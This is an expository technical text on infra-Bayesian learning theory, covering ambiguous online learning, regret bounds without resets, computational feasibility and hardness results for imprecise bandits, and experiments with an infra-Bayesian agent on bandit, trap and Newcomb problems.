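A bandit learner can ignore any part of a credal set that doesn't affect its reward. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that has to predict as precisely as the true model would allow. There are no actions, rewards or probabilities. Each hypothesis h assigns a set of possible labels to every instance x. The learner predicts a set of labels α, then sees one label y. Its prediction is correct if

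y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

where h* is the true hypothesis. For example, a program that compresses computer code could predict which symbols may come next. In the programming language Python, a line that begins "2=" has to continue with a second "=", while "2==" can continue in many ways. The prediction is *overconfident* if it leaves out the symbol that follows, and *underconfident* if it includes a symbol that the syntax forbids.

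The learner finds out about overconfident mistakes but not about underconfident ones. Suppose there are 1,000 instances. On one of them the label is always 1, and on the others it can be 0 or 1. If the learner predicts {0, 1} on the special instance, it makes an underconfident mistake every time without finding out. To find the special instance, it has to risk predicting {1}, and each time it is wrong it eliminates only one of the 1,000 hypotheses. Kosoy shows that the number of mistakes can reach 999. In ordinary online learning, where every instance has a single correct label, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses can make at most 9 mistakes by choosing its predictions well.

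If the number of instances is unlimited, an adversary can force about √N mistakes in N rounds by presenting √N instances √N times each. If the learner takes the risk on every instance, it can be wrong on nearly all of them. If it never takes the risk on one instance, that instance may be the special one, and the learner is then wrong all √N times it appears. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible mistake bound for any class is constant, of order √N or of order N.

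In a more lenient variant, the learner gives just one label, which counts as correct if it belongs to the true set. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses this variant to predict sequences. The variant suits an agent that has to choose one acceptable continuation but doesn't need to know them all.

### Learning without resets

The bandit theorems allow the opponent to remember earlier rounds. For example, drivers can change their habits because of last week's traffic lights. But each arm's credal set must stay the same, so the agent's choices can't change what will be possible later. The theorem for robust MDPs allows such changes within an episode, but its T counts episodes, so the bound is vacuous for an agent that has only one episode (T = 1).

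A designer could divide one long life into episodes of H steps and let the opponent choose the starting state of each. The model remains true, because the opponent could always choose the state where the previous episode ended. But the guaranteed value is now the value from the worst starting state. If the model contains a trap, the opponent can start every episode inside it. In the tiger example, every episode could begin with the tigers extinct, so the guarantee would be 0.

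The method gives a useful bound if the learner can reach every state within D steps on average, whatever the opponent does. Starting in a bad state then costs at most about D units of reward per stretch. Over N steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, the regret is of order

N · D/H + √(H³S³AN)

The first term accounts for the regret from bad starting states, and the second comes from Appel and Kosoy's bound. With the best choice of H, the total grows as N^(4/5). This is worse than the N^(2/3) that Wei and colleagues proved under the same condition, but their learner has to see the opponent's moves. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for D = 10, 20 states and 5 actions, stretches of 100 steps bring the bound on average regret down to 0.2 after 4 trillion steps. A direct analysis might give a much better bound.

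### Learning with hidden states

The general framework also covers hidden states. The agent's action for an episode can be a policy that depends on past observations, and the outcome can be the sequence of observations and rewards. The market estimator still works for a finite class of models, but whether the coefficient is small is an open question.

For unrestricted POMDPs, the coefficient can stay large even when ε is very small. The 30-step combination lock with two actions has about a billion possible combinations, one of which gives a reward 60% of the time while the rest do so 50% of the time. An agent that estimates 50% for every combination can't rule out all the alternatives until it has tried the combinations many times. The coefficient stays at about 0.1, the full loss from not knowing the combination, until ε² is below 5 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to about 200 billion episodes.

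Appel and Kosoy bound the coefficient for linear bandits and for robust MDPs with visible states. A similar bound for hidden states would need a condition on what the observations reveal, such as observability, that holds for every choice the opponent can make. On the two-button panel, the label is always informative if the model limits its reliability to between 70% and 90%. If the model allows anything from 50% to 90%, the opponent can make the label useless by choosing 50%, even if the real label is right 85% of the time.

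## Computing the policy and testing it in experiments

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses, but not how long it takes to compute each decision. Liu and colleagues' 2026 √K algorithm for stochastic games needs a list of more than 10^1,000 tables even for a small game. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for incomplete models isn't efficient either. With hidden states, planning is PSPACE-complete even for an agent that knows the model. A designer therefore has to check whether a computer can run the algorithm behind a bound, and how the resulting agent behaves.

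### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy proposes analysing learning problems in a fixed order, starting by ignoring computing time and determining whether the observations carry enough information for low regret. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs is a result of this kind.

The next goal is a *weakly feasible* algorithm, whose running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses. Posterior sampling with 1,000 hypotheses is an example, if the agent can compute the best policy for each one. But if each hypothesis consists of 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, there are about a billion hypotheses, and each further fact doubles the number.

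A *strongly feasible* algorithm takes polynomial time for the full hypothesis class, however many members it has. UCRL2 is strongly feasible for finite MDPs. There are infinitely many MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, but UCRL2 needs only 2,000 transition counts and the average rewards to plan. In 2018, Kosoy knew of guarantees at this level only in narrow settings, such as MDPs with few states.

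Kosoy leaves strong feasibility until last partly because a problem that is intractable in the worst case may be tractable in the cases that occur in practice. For example, finding the exact neural network weights that fit the data is NP-complete in general, yet deep learning often works. But a designer who replaces an exact step in the algorithm with a heuristic gives up part of the guarantee, because the regret bound then holds only to the extent that the heuristic's errors can be bounded.

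### A bandit problem that a computer can learn

In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed the computational complexity of Kosoy's imprecise bandits as an open question. Kosoy and Pathak have since answered it for several cases. In the main one, an arm x is a list of settings and an outcome y is a list of measurements. Each list ranges over a ball, which means that the squared distances of its entries from some central values add up to at most a fixed number. The reward is a linear function of x and y. A hypothesis consists of equations for the average outcome:

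C · E[y] + B · x + d = 0

The learner doesn't know B, C or d. As in the traffic example, the opponent can choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies the equations.

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if each decision takes time polynomial in T and in n, the length of the problem's description, and if its regret is at most P · T^(1−α), where P is also polynomial in n and α is a positive constant. Requiring only that the average regret vanishes would be too weak. A learner that needs 2ⁿ steps of computation could play at random for the first 2ⁿ rounds, after which 2ⁿ steps would count as polynomial in T. Its average regret would still vanish eventually, but for n = 50 it would learn nothing in the first 10¹⁵ rounds.

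Their algorithm combines each arm and outcome into a single list, w = (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis, the average values of w lie in a flat subspace that the learner doesn't know. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where it has seen outcomes and short in the others. It then scores each arm by

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ]

where r is the reward, p is the squared distance of w from the centre, measured in units of the ellipsoid's radius in that direction, and λ is about √T. The score is optimistic, because the penalty λ · p makes the learner discount bad outcomes unlike anything it has seen.

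The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the average of the n outcomes since it chose that arm satisfies n · p ≥ 1. It then stretches the ellipsoid towards that average and chooses again. The ellipsoid can grow only a limited number of times, so with 10 settings and 10 measurements, the learner chooses an arm at most about 360 times in a million rounds.

To choose an arm, the learner finds the maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes, which is usually hard to compute. Here the learner can replace the inner minimum with an equivalent maximum, which leaves a single maximisation problem with six quadratic constraints, however many settings and measurements there are. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

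The resulting regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms and factors polynomial in the dimensions and in 1/S, where S is the analogue of the sine in Kosoy's earlier bound. Kosoy and Pathak had a bound of order T^(2/3) and report that GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes.

The algorithm is strongly feasible, since the class contains infinitely many hypotheses. But with 10 settings, 10 measurements, S = 0.5 and rewards that vary by at most 1, the explicit bound falls below the total reward at stake only after about 300 trillion rounds. The theorem also gives no exponent for the running time, so it doesn't show that the algorithm would be fast in practice.

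### Small changes that make it intractable

Kosoy and Pathak changed one feature of this problem at a time:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | As above | Exists |
| Simplex | Ball | As above | Exists |
| Ball | Simplex | As above | None, under standard assumptions |
| Cube or other polytope | Ball | As above | None, under standard assumptions |
| Ball | Ball | C may depend on the arm | None, under standard assumptions |

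A simplex contains all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as the shares of a budget. A simplex of arms is easy to handle because no mixed arm is better than picking one of the corners at random. A simplex with n settings has only n corners, each putting everything on one setting, so an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm is enough. By contrast, a cube with n settings has 2ⁿ corners.

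In the last three cases, an efficient deterministic learner would imply P = NP. An efficient randomised learner would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most complexity theorists also consider very unlikely.

The proofs show that even planning is hard in these cases, and that an efficient learner could be used to plan. Someone who knows the true hypothesis can simulate the learner's environment, responding to each arm with the worst outcome the hypothesis permits. If the learner has low regret, most of the arms it plays are nearly optimal, so the arm from a randomly chosen round is probably a good plan.

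When the outcomes form a simplex, the hard planning problem is MAX-CUT in another form. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The arm assigns a flow to each link, and the squares of the flows add up to at most 1. Let tᵢ be the net flow into point i, times a small constant γ. The outcome contains two shares, pᵢ and qᵢ, for each point, plus a remainder. The hypothesis requires pᵢ − qᵢ to equal tᵢ on average, and the reward is the sum of all the pᵢ and qᵢ.

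The opponent keeps the reward low by setting the smaller share of each pair to 0, so the arm's guaranteed value is

|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |tₙ|

To maximise this, the planner has to divide the points into two groups, those that receive flow on balance and those that send it. Only links between the groups contribute. If there are c of them, the best plan spreads the flow evenly across them and has a value of 2γ√c. Knowing the best arm is therefore enough to find the largest possible c. In a triangle, at most two links can run between the groups, so the highest guaranteed value is 2.83γ. A network of 50 points can be divided in about 563 trillion ways.

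The proof for a cube of arms shows that how hard it is to find the best arm depends heavily on the shape of the set of arms. Each arm assigns a number xᵢ to each point, and the guaranteed value rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links. If each xᵢ can range from −1 to 1, the maximum is at a corner of the cube, and finding the best corner is again MAX-CUT. If the arms instead form a ball, so that the squares of the xᵢ add up to at most 1, the maximum is an eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly.

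In the proof for the last row, the difficulty arises because C depends on the arm. The equations can then multiply settings together, and the planner has to maximise a cubic polynomial over a ball, which is NP-hard. The opponent doesn't add to the difficulty, because the hypothesis fixes the average outcome completely.

Kosoy's linear setting allows equations of this kind, so under the same complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can have power-law regret on every problem that Kosoy's IUCB and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm cover. The regret bounds for these two algorithms still hold, but a designer who also needs polynomial running time has to choose a narrower class of problems.

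One option is to replace a simplex of outcomes with a ball that contains it, which weakens the guarantee. With three shares, for example, the surrounding disc includes impossible outcomes in which one share is −1/3. Another is to accept a fixed fraction of the guaranteed value, because these proofs rule out only algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the full value.

### Easy planning, hard learning

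An agent that can plan quickly for every hypothesis may still be unable to learn efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak prove this with a problem that amounts to appointing a committee of k people from a group of n. The true hypothesis states that the members of some committee U all get along, but places no constraint on any other pair. Each day, the learner appoints a committee and then sees which pairs in the whole group get along. The reward is the fraction of pairs on the appointed committee that get along.

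Planning is trivial, because an agent that knows U appoints U and is guaranteed a reward of 1. A learner doesn't know U, and the opponent can show it the same chart every day. After the first day, the learner has all the information it needs to earn the maximum reward, but to use that information it has to find k people on the chart who all get along. This is the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

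A weakly feasible algorithm could test all 17 trillion possible committees of 10 from a group of 100. An efficient learner would have to avoid such a search, and could then solve every NP problem in randomised polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which subroutines, besides a planner, would make efficient learning possible.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent for problems without states, such as bandits. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of the pairs described earlier, each with a scaled probability distribution and a constant for the reward in branches that did not occur. It keeps only the pairs that can determine a worst case, much as a list of corners describes a polytope.

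After an observation, the agent updates each pair separately. The update is linear and creates no new corners, so the list of pairs doesn't grow. For a bandit, the agent needs only how often it has pulled each arm and how often that arm gave a reward, not the full history. It then compares a fixed list of candidate policies and picks the one with the best worst case.

The list can become long when the agent combines beliefs. The agent joins the lists of two sets if it can't assign probabilities to the sets, but otherwise it has to form a weighted combination for every choice of one pair from each set, so ten sets with two pairs each can produce 1,024 combinations. A ball has infinitely many extreme points, so no finite list can represent it exactly. Kosoy and Pathak's learner avoids this problem by storing its ellipsoid as a matrix, which has 441 entries in the earlier example.

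As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single distribution, so that it had no worst case to consider. Its choices and regret on four two-armed bandits exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Aryal and colleagues then tested an incomplete model in which arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 per step below that of the better arm, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall 0.5 below. However, each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

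They list the agent's linear regret as a limitation. The regret is linear because they compare the agent with the arm that is actually better. The agent has no regret here relative to the guaranteed value, which is the benchmark in Kosoy and Appel's theorems.

A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, transparent box alone. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly switched from taking both boxes to taking only the opaque one at α = 0.55, where the two averages are equal. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so the experiment tested only planning.

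### The price of caution

The most informative experiment is a bandit with a possible trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world nothing else happens. In a risky world, the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns equal probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms but none to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a 1% or 99% probability of a risky world:

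| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Versions that used posterior sampling instead did about as badly with the wrong prior, and their median regret was 595.2.

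The regrets are for runs of 100 steps with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. At that rate, the trapped arm yields 9.6 less per pull on average than the other arm. With the wrong prior, the Bayesian agent keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, which happens within 100 pulls in about 63% of cases.

In safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because that arm could be the trap. It earned about 30 units of reward in a typical run, compared with nearly 70 for the Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues don't report running times, so the experiment shows how much reward the agent lost by being cautious, but not how much computing time it needed.

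The comparison depends heavily on the prior. If α is the probability of a risky world, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other arm 0.3, so avoiding the higher-reward arm is better when α is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that started with even odds would therefore also have avoided that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its designer doesn't have to decide whether α is above 4%. If the designer knows that only 1% of worlds are risky, leaving this out of the model loses more than half of the reward in nearly every run.

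The experiment also doesn't test unrealizability, which is the main reason for using incomplete models. The Bayesian agent's hypothesis class contains the risky world, but the agent assigns it too little probability, and a single catastrophe corrects this. A harder test would use an environment that no Bayesian hypothesis describes but that a simple incomplete model allows, such as a sequence with one predictable part and one part too complex to simulate.

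### Testing a worst-case claim by simulation

A worst-case guarantee covers every environment the model allows, while a simulation tests one at a time. The guarantee concerns expected reward, so a single unlucky run doesn't refute it, but an average clearly below the guaranteed value over many runs would reveal an error in the proof or the code. Success in randomly chosen environments is much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds. If the agent fails in one environment out of a thousand, 200 random tests have only an 18% chance of including one where it fails.

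In some small problems, a tester can find the worst case exactly. For the bandit with intervals, the expected reward of a fixed policy is lowest at a corner of the permitted range, so the tester only has to check four corners. But an opponent that reacts to the past can pick a different corner after each history. Over five rounds with two arms and two possible rewards, it can face 341 histories, which gives it about 10²⁰⁵ strategies. A useful test would therefore have to compute the opponent's best response to the agent instead of sampling opponents.

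Simulations are better suited to measuring what the theorems leave out, such as the reward an agent gives up when the world is not hostile. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss in safe worlds. Their agent handles only small hypothesis classes and a finite number of outcomes, and they leave multi-step decisions to future work. Simulations can also measure how far an agent's actual regret is below a bound with very large constants.

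### Compact models that are quick to plan with

A realistic model has far too many states to list, so a planner has to exploit structure in how the model describes them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that a suitable family of hypotheses should give simple hypotheses more probability and be rich enough for the real world. The agent should be able to compute a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in polynomial time and, if there are no traps, learn efficiently with a good regret bound. Kosoy expected the learning requirement to be stricter than the planning one, and the committee problem confirms that a family can meet one requirement without meeting the other, at least for bandits.

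General computer programs are compact but can run for any length of time, and Kosoy reports that simply limiting their running time doesn't work well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore looks for a language whose building blocks are easy to plan with. The most developed proposal for planning, *compositional polytope-MDPs*, builds large models from small ones with two operations.

The first operation joins parts that don't interact and that change at their own times. Suppose the 20 objects in the earlier example, which had 10 conditions each and 10²⁰ joint states, are machines. If the machines don't affect one another, if their rewards add up, and if work on one takes nothing away from the others, a planner can treat them separately and needs only 200 states in total.

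The second operation, *time hierarchy*, combines fast and slow processes. Kosoy's idea is that a fast process has time to settle into a steady pattern before the slow one changes. For example, the condition of a factory's machines might change from minute to minute, and its product range from year to year. A planner for the product range then needs to know only the long-run results the machines can achieve, not their condition at any given minute.

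Time hierarchy also gives a natural definition of *instrumental values*, the values things have only because they help achieve a further goal. A stock of spare parts may earn nothing today, but the plan for the coming years can give it a value that is then used in daily planning.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* claims polynomial planning time for this language, but only when the model is known. It leaves regret bounds for learning an unknown model to future work, first for any algorithm and then for efficient ones. The language also doesn't yet describe how the agent's observations and actions relate to the model's states, and in practice an agent would have to learn this relation.

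*String machines* are an alternative that builds MDPs and other automata from diagrams. The unrestricted version can express any computer program, so it has the same problem as programs, but Kosoy sees natural ways to limit it. Deep learning may also work because it already favours hypotheses of the right kind. Kosoy gives this line of research a lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

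Compositional polytope-MDPs also don't have an infra-Bayesian version yet. The opponent makes even the first operation harder, because its choices can connect parts that don't otherwise interact. Suppose each of the 20 machines earns 1 unit a day, and the opponent can break at most one. The factory is guaranteed 19 units a day, but a planner that considers each machine separately has to assume that it is the broken one, so the planner can't guarantee any earnings.
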